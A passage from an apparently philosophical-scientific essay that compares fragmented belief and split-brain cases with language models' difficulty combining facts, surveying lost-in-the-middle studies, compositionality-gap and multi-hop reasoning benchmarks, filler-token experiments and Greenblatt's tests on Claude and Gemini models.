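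Elga and Rayo use the same method for a split-brain patient who sees a chicken on the left and a shovel on the right. He says he saw a shovel, but when asked to hand over a toy like what he saw, he hands over a toy chicken. An access table can record both responses without assigning him a single belief about what he saw. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), they develop the approach into a theory of rational choice, in which a person has a separate set of degrees of belief for each kind of choice.

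### Does fragmentation explain anything?

Aaron Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that fragments are not real parts of the mind and that talking about them explains nothing. He discusses a version of Lewis's example in which a man called Magellan has inconsistent beliefs about two streets. Norby argues that we don't explain Magellan's behaviour by saying that he acts on a belief when its fragment is active. As far as he can see, a fragment being active just means that its beliefs are guiding behaviour, so the supposed law is only that people act on their beliefs when they act on them.

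One could avoid this by stating the conditions under which each belief becomes active. Psychologists already study such conditions, which include how recently someone recalled a memory and whether there is a cue for it. A person who cannot name the capital of Oregon may remember it after seeing the letters "Sal". But Norby argues that once we know these conditions, we no longer need fragments. Fragments also do not match the memory systems that psychologists distinguish. A picture of an octopus can remind someone of facts about octopuses and none about spiders, even if the same system stores both.

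Elga and Rayo reply that an access table is not meant to describe the mind's mechanisms. They compare it to ordinary decision theory, which assigns people degrees of belief without describing how the brain produces them. They accept that a table with a separate row for every tiny difference in circumstances would merely list behaviour. A table's rows must therefore be broad enough to reveal a pattern, but narrow enough to capture most of what the person is disposed to do.

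This answers the charge of triviality fairly well. A row stating that Jack cannot get from an apartment number to a name predicts that he will also fail when he reads the number on an envelope or hears it over the phone, and that prediction could turn out to be false. But the row does not explain why he fails. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* raises a similar problem: either fragmentation restates what it should explain, or the explanation comes from facts about access. The same table could describe a person with a cut connection or one with a weak memory cue, so finding the cause takes further evidence.

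Norby also argues that fragmentation makes belief too easy to have. If believing something only means acting on it in some circumstances, then a man who goes along with a friend's remark about "the man with the gold tooth" believes that the tooth is gold, even if he knows that it isn't. Elga and Rayo can avoid this result because they deny that access in a single situation is enough for belief. On their view, we can appropriately say that someone believes something if the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with that belief. Going along with a single remark would presumably not be enough.

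Fragmentation also differs from a shortage of processing capacity. Andy Egan, in *Seeing and believing* (2008), argues that some minds would do better to stay fragmented even if they had spare processing capacity. This could be true of a mind whose senses produce beliefs immediately but sometimes mislead it, because keeping those beliefs separate from the rest would limit the damage from an error.

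Conversely, people can lack processing power without being fragmented. Wolfgang Schwarz considers a chess player who does not realise that a move allows an easy checkmate. The player knows the rules and can see every piece, so has the relevant information but fails to access it. Schwarz thinks it is a crude simplification to say that this information is stored in different fragments, since the player may not have worked out what follows from it. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* accordingly distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access.

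### Dormant memories and present experiences

Philosophers usually describe Lewis's mistake about Nassau Street as fragmentation of belief, not as disunity of consciousness. Theses about the unity of consciousness concern the conscious states that a person has at one time, and a belief about a street is not a conscious state while the person is asleep or thinking about something else. Someone whose consciousness is fully unified at every moment may never combine two beliefs simply because nothing brings both to mind at the same time.

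Access unity also applies to dormant beliefs, so a person can fail to combine two stored facts in two ways. The person may not recall both facts when they are needed, as happened to Jack, or both may be active and still not combine. Only the second kind of failure resembles the split-brain cases, at least if Bayne is wrong to think that "key" and "ring" alternate.

Reminding the person of both facts can help tell these apart. Lewis could combine his three beliefs once he was reminded of them, whereas the split-brain patient receives both words at the same instant and still cannot combine them. Putting both facts in a language model's prompt serves much the same purpose.

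## Tests with the facts in the prompt

Putting two facts in a prompt makes them available to the model's attention, but the model still has to pick them out from the rest of the text. This differs from reminding a person of two facts, which brings both to mind. We therefore need to know how well models find single facts in a prompt before we can interpret their failures to combine two.

### One passage among many

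Liu and colleagues used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. They filled the rest of the prompt with passages that didn't contain the answer, choosing the ones a search system rated most relevant, so these passages were often on the question's topic. They varied the position of the answer by changing only the order of the passages.

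The table gives the percentage of questions that four models answered correctly when the prompt contained 20 passages. For comparison, the last two columns give their scores with only the passage that contained the answer and with no passages.

| Model | Right passage 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Only the right passage | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 | 56.1 |
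| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 | 35.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 | 31.5 |

Only GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores formed a deep U-shape. LongChat-13B did well when the right passage came first, but scored barely higher when it came last than when it was in the middle. The other two models' scores varied by less than five points. Adding the other passages lowered every model's score, wherever the right one was. MPT-30B-Instruct lost about 26 points even with the right passage in its best position, several times what it lost when the passage was moved to the middle.

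The failure also grew with the number of passages, as one would expect from a capacity limit. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer context window scored 61.0% when the right passage came fifth out of ten, 54.1% when it came tenth out of twenty, and 50.5% when it came tenth out of thirty. This version and the standard one had almost identical scores on prompts that fitted into both windows, so the longer window itself made almost no difference.

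Liu and colleagues tested whether the U-shape arose because the models had learned to treat the passages as search results ranked by relevance, and so relied most on the first. They shuffled the wrong passages and stated in the prompt that the order was random, but the U-shape remained. It also remained when they replaced the wrong passages with random ones from Wikipedia, although all the models' scores rose.

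### Finding an exact match

Liu and colleagues then tested retrieval alone. They gave models 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers (long strings of letters and digits), followed by one identifier whose partner the model had to return. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. With 300 pairs, the accuracy of the long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the matching pair was in the worst position in the list.

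But this version got every answer right when the researchers put the wanted identifier before the pairs as well as after them. The model could then compare each pair with the identifier as it processed them, instead of processing them all without knowing which one mattered. Its original problem seems to have been how much it could do once it knew what to look for. The problem was not the amount of text, because the prompt was slightly longer in this condition. The timing of the tone mattered in Sperling's experiment too, but that was because his subjects' memory of the letters faded, whereas a model's prompt remains available.

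Putting the question before the Wikipedia passages hardly helped. In this test, the model cannot rely on an exact match and has to identify which of several related passages answers the question.

Each question in these two tasks needs only one passage or one pair, so the tasks measure only whether a model can access individual facts. A model could pass both and still be unable to combine any two facts it finds.

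### Newer models and harder searches

Models have become much better at exact searches. In *Facts as First Class Objects*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 99% to 100% of questions about single drug facts at every list length up to 7,000 facts. The researchers also wrote 1,000 facts that differed only in small details, such as the mutation of a gene, and the model never confused them. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 100% when they could read the full text, and a Claude Opus model scored 95%.

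GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did far worse. It answered 93% of the questions on one list of 1,000 facts and none on four other lists of the same length. The researchers suspect that it hit a hard limit on length or refused to answer, since a gradual decline in its ability to use the facts would be unlikely to produce such different scores.

These questions name the drug and the protein exactly as the fact does, so the model can search for matching words. In 2025, Modarressi and colleagues designed a test called NoLiMa to remove those matches. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden. Models did worse on NoLiMa as the text got longer, according to the summary in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026).

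To answer the question about Dresden, a model has to combine a fact in the prompt with the stored fact that the opera house is in Dresden. NoLiMa is therefore a kind of joint test, but lengthening the text doesn't make this inference harder. A model that answers correctly when the text is short and fails when it is long can combine the two facts, and has most likely failed to find the sentence without matching words to guide it.

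Two benchmarks that OpenAI released in 2025 involve several targets. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem about tapirs, and the model has to reproduce its reply to one of them, the third, for example. In GraphWalks, the prompt lists the links in a network, and the model has to find the points that are a certain number of steps from a given starting point. GraphWalks clearly requires the model to combine facts, but an overall score doesn't show whether the model could have stated each link it needed. A model that answers wrongly might have missed a link, miscounted the steps, or had every link available and failed to combine them.

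Even a system with perfect access unity would do worse on questions that need two facts than on questions that need one. If a model finds each fact 80% of the time and its misses are independent, it will find both only 64% of the time. A score on joint questions suggests difficulty with combining facts only if it falls below a baseline calculated this way.

### Two facts out of five hundred

One result seems far lower than accuracy on single facts would predict. *Facts as First Class Objects* includes 19 questions that each require two facts from a list of 500. With the whole list in the prompt, the model answered six correctly (31.6%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had correctly answered every question about single facts from a list of this length. If the two facts had been as easy to find as single facts, nearly all the joint answers should have been right.

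This is weaker evidence of disunity than it seems. With so few questions, the model's true success rate could plausibly be from about 13% to 57%. The researchers do not state which model they used for these questions, and did not check whether it could answer a separate question about each of the two facts.

The joint questions also run in a different direction from the questions about single facts, which name a drug, a protein and a type of measurement and require the model to supply the value. In the researchers' example of a joint question, the model has to give the IC50 (a measure of a drug's potency) of the drug that inhibits two proteins, EGFR and ALK. It therefore has to get from the proteins to the drug, and may have the same trouble as Jack, who could get from his neighbour's name to her apartment but not back. It also has to do a good deal of searching before it has two facts to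 combine, because it must compare all the drugs listed for one protein with all those listed for the other.

The researchers compared putting the facts in the prompt with their own method, which looks up the relevant facts in a database and shows the model only those. This method got 15 of the 19 questions right and failed on the other four because it did not break the question down into the correct lookups. The improvement shows that most of the questions were answerable. But the method removed the need to search the prompt, shortened the prompt and split the question into steps all at once, so we can't tell which change helped.

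### Asking for each fact and then for both

Meng and colleagues used a better design, in which they asked a model the joint question and also asked about each fact separately. In their example, the joint question is which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and another reports that Temple was chief of protocol. The first sub-question is who played the part. The second is which position Shirley Temple held, so it starts from the bridge entity, Temple, as the second step of the joint question does.

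The researchers discarded every question that the models could answer with either document missing, so a correct answer should depend on both. They then translated the material from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese so they could put the question and each document in different languages.

Their main model was Google's Gemma-3-27B. Of the joint questions it got wrong, it had answered both sub-questions correctly in up to 18%. In at least 82%, it also got one or both of the sub-questions wrong, so most of its failures are not candidates for disunity.

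Mixing languages does not explain the remaining cases. The 18% figure comes from the condition in which the question and both documents were in Chinese, and mixing languages raised the share only for Russian.

| Language of the question | Everything in that language | Languages mixed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 11% |
| French | 16% | 10% |
| Russian | 3% | 5% |
| Arabic | 17% | 10% |
| Chinese | 18% | 8% |

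Language had a clearer effect on Gemma's overall scores. Meng and colleagues scored its answers by their word overlap with the expected answer. For questions in English, Gemma scored 56.1 when both documents were in English, 55.5 when the document identifying the actress was in another language, and 48.6 when the document containing the final answer was in another language. Gemma seems to have had more trouble extracting an answer from a text in another language, or expressing it in the language of the question, than connecting the two documents. If connecting them had been the main problem, changing the language of either one should have lowered the score by a similar amount.

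Wording may account for many of the 18%. Under this kind of scoring, a model loses credit if it answers "1950s" when the expected answer is "From the 1950s to the 1970s", or names one musician when the expected answer lists three. When the researchers classified 2,500 of Gemma's answers with the help of another model, the two most common types of error were imprecise answers and factual mistakes.

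Another of their results suggests that access was often not the only problem. They retested Gemma on the cases in which it had answered both sub-questions but failed the joint one. It answered the first sub-question, used that answer in the second, and then received the joint question together with both sub-questions and its answers. The position that Shirley Temple held would already be in the prompt as the answer to the second sub-question, so the model only had to repeat it. Its average score on these cases rose from about 7 to about 40 out of 100. Giving it the correct answers to the sub-questions made little further difference.

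Lack of access to two documents does not explain why a model still scores 40 when given the right answer. The model may be phrasing its final answer differently from its answer to the sub-question, or the translated expected answers may not match. In either case, the true share of failures to combine facts is probably well below 18%.

The rise from 7 to 40 still suggests that some of these failures were real. Telling the model to think step by step helped less than giving it the sub-questions, possibly because it did not always break the question down correctly. The prompt contained only two documents, so the amount of text is an unlikely cause. The cause could be a capacity limit, with too few layers left after the model identifies the actress, or a missing route from a description in one document to a name in another. Leading the model through the steps would help in either case.

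### Using a fact without being able to state it

Gemma also showed the opposite pattern, answering the joint question correctly but getting the first sub-question wrong when asked it alone. This was true of 33% of its correct joint answers for questions in Chinese with the languages mixed, and 7% when everything was in English. The model apparently found Shirley Temple's government position without being able to identify who had played Corliss Archer.

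The first document did affect the model's answers. Meng and colleagues measured how much removing parts of the text changed the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The first document accounted for at least a third of the total effect of the two documents. In most conditions, the first document mattered more when the model had failed the first sub-question than when it had answered everything correctly. Extra documents on similar topics also lowered the model's scores more than unrelated ones did, which suggests that the model relied on what the first document was about.

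Some of these cases may again be due to scoring, since a model can write a foreign name in Chinese in several ways. If others are genuine, the model could use the bridge entity to reach the right answer but could not report it, so the entity was not fully accessible by Bayne and Chalmers's definition. The split-brain patient who picks out a key but says she saw only "ring" is in a somewhat similar position. A correct joint answer therefore doesn't prove that a model could have reported both facts.

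The order of the documents also mattered in these same cases, with the model doing worse when the document with the final answer came before the one identifying the actress. Meng and colleagues put the question before the documents as well as after them, so the model already had the question when it processed them. But if the passage on Shirley Temple's career comes first, the model has to process it before anything in the prompt has connected her with the film.

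### A U-shape before any training

Attention can reach every position in the prompt, so it is not obvious why position should matter. Chowdhury (2026) argues in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that the U-shape comes from the network's design and is there before training begins.

At that stage the weights are random, so no token has any reason to attend to one word more than another. On average, each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all the tokens before it. The rule that tokens cannot draw on later ones is called causal masking. In a prompt of four tokens, it produces the following shares:

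| | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 | From token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Token 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The model predicts the next word from the last token, here token 4. After one layer, this token's list of numbers is an equal average of all four tokens' lists. For token 4, the second layer averages the four lists again, but each is now a mixture. Token 1 makes up all of the first list, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its share of the result is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 4, or about 52%. Token 4 makes up a quarter of the fourth list and none of the others, so its share is 1/16, or about 6%. Every extra layer increases the first token's advantage, because it feeds into every later token.

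This explains why the start of a prompt has an advantage, but it also implies that the end should do worst. Chowdhury attributes the other half of the U to transformers' residual connections, through which each layer adds its result to the list already at a position instead of replacing it. Suppose that at each layer a token keeps half of its own list and takes the other half from the average. After two layers, a quarter of the last token's list has come through unchanged, half has gone through one round of averaging, and a quarter has gone through two. Token 4's share of that list is then 1/4 + (1/2 × 1/4) + (1/4 × 1/16), or about 39%.

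| Share of the last token's list | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, averaging only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, averaging only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, keeping half at each | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

With both ingredients, the two ends of the prompt have more influence than the middle. Chowdhury derived a general formula for any number of layers and tokens, and compared its predictions with an untrained version of Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, on prompts of 2,048 tokens. Chowdhury measured each position's influence by how much a small change there would alter the model's final list at the last position. The predicted and measured rankings of positions had a correlation of 0.99. Some researchers had attributed the effect to rotary position embeddings, a common way to mark each token's position, but the curve hardly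 changed when Chowdhury removed them from the untrained model.

Chowdhury describes the middle of the prompt as a "dead zone" whose influence shrinks with the factorial of the number of layers. With 24 layers, that would reduce its influence by a factor of about 10²², but this figure applies to a network that only averages. Residual connections let information from the middle skip most of the averaging, and in the untrained network the most influential positions had only about 100 times the influence of the least influential. Full training widened the gap to about 1,000 times and added sharp peaks in influence, some at the boundaries between documents.

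Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, offer only partial support. They measured how much each position contributed to the prediction of the next word, layer by layer, in four trained models reading ten words at a time. The pattern stayed almost the same when they scrambled the words, so it did not depend on what the text was about. The advantage of recent words grew steadily with depth, but that of early words was slight and mostly faded after the first layers. Some of the growth in the later layers was inevitable, because in the last layer the model reads its prediction from the final position. In a 50-word version of the test, the disadvantage of the middle words was clearer.

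Chowdhury does not claim that influence, in this sense, measures how accurately a model can retrieve a fact. Training teaches a model to attend to what is relevant, so a position that has little influence on average could still have a lot when it contains the answer.

### A U-shape from the demands of training

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, argue that models learn the effect from their training text. On their account, some of that text requires a model to recall things from anywhere in the preceding passage, while some requires mainly the most recent part. A model that adapts to both demands would end up favouring the beginning and the end.

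To test this, they trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. In one task, free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In another, it had to give only the last one to seven words. Models trained on free recall got nearly every word right, and tended to start with the first word and continue in order. Models trained on the second task were better with words nearer the end. When GPT-2 was trained on both tasks together, its free recall was better for words at the start and end of the list than for those in the middle. Llama still recalled nearly the whole list, but sometimes began at the start and sometimes near the end.

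The advantage of late words follows directly from a task that rewards them. The advantage of early words is harder to explain, because free recall rewards all positions equally. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it partly to causal masking. An older type of network that reads one word at a time showed the same advantage for early words, but T5, whose encoder lets each word draw on both earlier and later ones, did not.

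The researchers also point to attention sinks, which are tokens at the start of a text that attract a lot of attention even when they mean little. When they disrupted the attention layers that had strong sinks, the advantage for early words disappeared and free recall got worse, but recall of the last few words barely changed. The intervention was fairly imprecise, since it disrupted whole layers, and in GPT-2 it reduced recall across the whole list.

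The researchers compare these curves with published results on people, who also remember the first and last words of a list best. Psychologists have argued that this is a sensible adaptation, because recent information is more likely to be useful again soon and starting from the beginning is an efficient way to recall a whole list. The models resemble people in where they begin and in their tendency to move on to the next word. But the models can still attend to every word of the list, while people have to recall it from memory, so similar curves don't show that a model forgets the middle as a person might.

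### Whether the two accounts conflict

The accounts are mostly compatible, because Chowdhury explains why an untrained network gives the middle of the prompt less influence, and Salvatore and colleagues explain when a trained network recalls it less accurately. Both attribute the advantage of early positions partly to causal masking. They disagree more about the advantage of late positions, which Chowdhury attributes to residual connections and Salvatore and colleagues attribute to tasks that reward recent information.

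For accuracy, the evidence favours training as the cause. The models that Salvatore and colleagues trained only on free recall had the same causal masking and residual connections as any other GPT-2, but they recalled words from every part of the list almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 2 model favoured only the end of the prompt, while the two larger ones, which have the same basic design, showed a U-shape. They also tested Flan-UL2, whose encoder has no causal masking. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across positions on prompts no longer than those it had trained on, but on longer prompts it too did worse in the middle, which causal masking cannot explain. Chowdhury's conclusion that the phenomenon is "a structural inevitability" is therefore too strong for accuracy, though it may hold for influence in an untrained network. Chowdhury accepts elsewhere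 in the paper that training could overcome the bias.

If Chowdhury is right, information in the middle of the prompt starts out with a weaker effect on the answer, and the model learns more slowly to use it. This would limit how easily information flows from certain positions. It differs from an access bottleneck because even a single fact in the middle would be at a disadvantage.

Salvatore and colleagues deny that models lose the middle of a list because they lack room for it. GPT-2 could recall all 64 words when that was its only task, but it did worse in the middle when it also had to learn to give the last few, even though the list was no longer. The small model seems to have lacked the ability to learn two tasks at once, though it also had to write more in each trial. Llama did much better, but it differs from GPT-2 in design as well as size, so its success doesn't prove that extra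 capacity helped.

Neither account implies that two facts in a prompt should interfere with each other. If position were the only problem, moving two documents from the middle of a long prompt to its ends should improve a model's answers to both the sub-questions and the joint question. If the model could answer both sub-questions wherever the documents were but still failed the joint question, position could not be the reason.

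## Tests with facts learned in ordinary training

When a model fails to combine two facts it learned in training, the cause cannot be that it lost them in the middle of a long text. But researchers can seldom read all of a model's training data, as they can a prompt, so they may not be able to tell how it reached a correct answer. If a model correctly names the capital of the country where a singer was born, it may have combined two facts, or the singer's name may have appeared beside that capital many times in its training data. Researchers therefore need to check right answers as carefully as wrong ones.

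### The compositionality gap

As Meng and colleagues did with documents, researchers ask the two-hop question and also ask for each stored fact separately, then exclude the cases where the model lacks one of the facts. The compositionality gap is the share of the remaining cases where the model gets the two-hop question wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, trace the idea to Press and colleagues, who found such a gap in OpenAI's GPT-3 models in 2022, using questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic topics.

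Khandelwal and Pavlick compared models on four tasks, one of which goes from a book to its author and then to the author's year of birth. Larger Llama 3 models from Meta had a smaller gap, which fell from 72% in the smallest model, with one billion weights, to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion. The last increase in size, from 70 billion, did not reduce it further. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%.

Part of this gap probably has nothing to do with latent composition. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, and they still failed in 18% and 31% of the cases in which they knew both facts. The form of the prompt may be one reason. The main tests showed ten examples, such as a book title followed by a year, without stating the question. The model had to work out that this was the year of the author's birth and not, say, of publication.

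### Right answers that need only one fact

A model can also get a two-hop question right without using both facts, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and then which country hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, and a model that has often seen her name near "United States" could give the right answer by association. It could also ignore her and guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries. Yang and colleagues searched a public collection of training text and found that the celebrity and the answer appeared together for 85% of Press and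 colleagues' questions, which leaves those questions open to the first kind of shortcut.

For their own test, they kept only questions whose starting name and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. This left 7,232 questions, which they put to 41 models. They also asked each model the questions with the name missing ("In the year the person was born...") and discarded a correct answer if the model could still give it without the name. They also excluded answers in which the model wrote down the bridge entity. The table shows how often the two best models answered correctly when they knew both facts.

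| Model | All questions | Bridge entity is a country | Bridge entity is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 96% of the questions had a year as the intermediate answer. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it answered 92.8% correctly. Without the precautions against shortcuts, the models' average score on similar questions was about three times as high.

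These models date from 2024, and newer ones do better, but the contrast between countries and years is still useful. Both kinds of question need two lookups in one forward pass. GPT-4o evidently had enough layers when the bridge entity was a country, so a general shortage of layers does not explain why it failed with years. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together more often in training data. If so, questions that go through a year would fail because the model lacks a route between the two facts.

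The difference between the country and year questions may come from the subjects they started from. Of the 166 questions that went through a country, 138 started from a university. A university's name often hints at where it is, although the researchers removed the obvious cases. The questions about years mostly started from people, and people whose names never appear alongside the answer in billions of documents are likely to be obscure. A model may be able to state such a person's year of birth when asked, but retrieve it too late in the forward pass to use it for anything else.

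At least some of the successes came from combining separate facts. The developers of OLMo 7B, a small model, published all its training text in order, so the researchers could confirm that the starting name and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. Of 110 questions for which the model learned both facts during training, it eventually answered 13 correctly, and in 12 of those it had learned the separate facts first. One of the questions was to name the national anthem of the country where the Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located, which is the Philippines.

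### Chains that run through numbers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested later models on questions in which the bridge entity is usually a number. Each question starts with a fact whose value is a whole number, such as the age at which a person died or how many representatives a US state has. The model then has to use that number to identify an element by its atomic number, a state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of a prize in the year 1900 plus the number. A third step might ask for the state's flower or the day of the month on which the prizewinner was born. One two-hop question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to recall that rubidium is element 37 and then who won in 1937.

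Greenblatt relied on pairing unrelated facts to prevent shortcuts, since few texts are likely to mention, for example, rubidium and the 1937 prize together. He did not search training text as Yang and colleagues had. He also made sure that always giving the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time, and he avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

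He told the models to answer immediately. In some conditions he added filler tokens (text with no useful content) after the question, using the numbers from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, question only | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, question only | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4, from 2023, managed 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

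Missing knowledge does not explain the failures, at least for Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the whole set when it could reason in writing. If combining facts caused no extra errors, it should have answered about 99% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. But it did worse than Opus 4, which got 31% at best.

Gemini's two-hop score with filler suggests that it links two facts correctly 60% of the time. If that rate held for every link, Gemini would get 36% of three-hop questions right, because they have two links, and about 22% of four-hop questions, which have three. It got 34% of the three-hop questions right, close to the prediction, but scores on four-hop questions were near chance, well below 22%. This looks more like a limit on the length of the chain than a steady loss at each link, although the comparison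 is imperfect because the longer questions draw on a different mix of facts.

How readily a model recalls the facts may also matter. On a set of two-hop questions that Greenblatt thought used better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, and he tentatively guesses that this is because Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, which this set left out.

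Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he wrote the start of each reply himself and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back. Gemini might still have reasoned occasionally without the service he used to access it returning that reasoning. He puts the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%. He had limited each reply to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for hidden reasoning, and raising the limit barely changed the results. Gemini also did not do well on four-hop questions, though it should have if it had been writing out hidden steps.

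### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens give a model more computation without stating the bridge entity, a condition that is hard to arrange for a person. A chain of thought provides both the extra computation and the bridge entity.

Filler gives the model more room to work in parallel. The model processes every filler token through all its layers, so it has hundreds of additional positions at which to look things up. But filler does not allow a longer sequence of steps, because information still has to move up through the same number of layers. In Greenblatt's tests, repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. Repetition may have a further benefit, since the model can process the opening words of the second copy with the end of the question already available.

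*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler tokens than when they answered directly. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) credit Greenblatt with showing that the most capable commercial models do benefit from filler, and they extend his finding to two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks asks for the last letter of the capital of an Indian state. With filler, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. On chains of simple equations given in the prompt, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%.

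Filler improved accuracy only when it came after the question. Brauer and colleagues found no improvement when they put it first, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question. Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet helped about equally, but scrambled sequences helped less. Not every large model benefited. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the question about letters and nothing on addition.

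More room for computation should help with a capacity limit but would not overcome a partition. When filler turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model must already have learned some way to get from the first fact to the second, so a missing route is an unlikely explanation for those questions. A missing route could still explain the questions that stayed wrong, which for Opus 4 were more than two thirds of the two-hop questions.

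### Adding two facts and then using the sum

Greenblatt's most telling result comes from comparing two kinds of question. In the first, the model adds two recalled numbers, such as a person's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. In the second, it must also name the element whose atomic number equals the sum.

| Model | Give the sum | Name the element with that number |
|---|---|---|
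| Claude Opus 4.5, question repeated five times | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 89.0% | 36.0% |

Addition is a stricter test of joint access than an ordinary two-hop question. A system could answer a two-hop question as the two clerks did, by passing on a name, but to add two numbers it has to use both to produce a single result. Opus 4.5 usually did this with two stored facts and no written steps, so by any reasonable standard it had joint access to them within a single forward pass.

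It can also almost always name the element with a given atomic number. If it had been as reliable after working out the sum, it would have named the right element about 85% of the time. The two sets of questions differ slightly, because the second leaves out atomic numbers as starting facts and only uses sums small enough to be atomic numbers. Smaller sums should, if anything, be easier.

In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao proposed a question to test whether later models would learn to combine facts without a chain of thought. It asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube. Euler died at 76, so the sum is 82, and element 82 is lead. Opus 4.5 got this question wrong in all 128 attempts. Yet it can state that element 82 is lead, and it gives sums reliably enough that it can probably get to 82. So it failed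 to combine the sum it had to work out with the fact about lead, rather than the two facts in the question with each other.

One explanation is that the model runs out of layers. It can recall both numbers in parallel, but it can add them only after recalling them, and look up the element only after adding them. Brauer and colleagues found signs of this timing in DeepSeek V3. When the model added two recalled numbers correctly, the sum became detectable only in the last layers, too late to look up anything else. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation based on small models trained from scratch. The later layers of these models had learned to turn a retrieved fact into an answer, but not to look up a second fact from it.

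The results for Gemini favour the first explanation. It answered the question about Euler and the cube correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it. If its later layers had never learned to look up an element from a number they had just received, filler should have made little difference. Filler doesn't add layers, but it could let the model finish recalling the numbers and adding them in earlier layers. Opus 4.5 failed every time, which fits either explanation.

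Accuracy declines gradually as models have more numbers to add. Greenblatt found that models are better at adding several recalled numbers than at following a chain of the same length, although the difference was smaller than he had expected. When Gemini had to add six numbers, its answer was within 10 of the true total 75% of the time, and the typical total was 288. It must have been using most of the six facts at once. Its wrong answers tended to be too low, perhaps because it sometimes skipped a number.

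Weaker models often fail at the addition itself. DeepSeek V3 gave the right sum of two recalled numbers only 21% of the time, or 24% with filler. When its answer was wrong, Brauer and colleagues could typically still detect both recalled numbers inside the model as it processed the filler, but not the sum. Of all the results with stored facts, this comes closest to showing two contents that are both present but not combined. But the pattern is an average over many questions, and researchers may be able to detect a number that the model could not have reported or reasoned from at that point.

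### The same chains with the facts supplied

If Opus 4.5 had too few layers to take several steps in a row, it should also fail when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt tested this by giving it a lookup table for each step, such as a list of the physics prize winner for each year. When he repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

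It therefore has enough layers to follow at least three links in a row if it can find each one in the text. As Greenblatt points out, this task requires no knowledge, because the model can match the exact wording at each step. Recalling a stored fact probably takes more layers than finding a matching entry in a table, or has to happen in particular layers. The limit would then be on how many successive recalls fit into one forward pass, which is narrower than a general limit on sequential steps.

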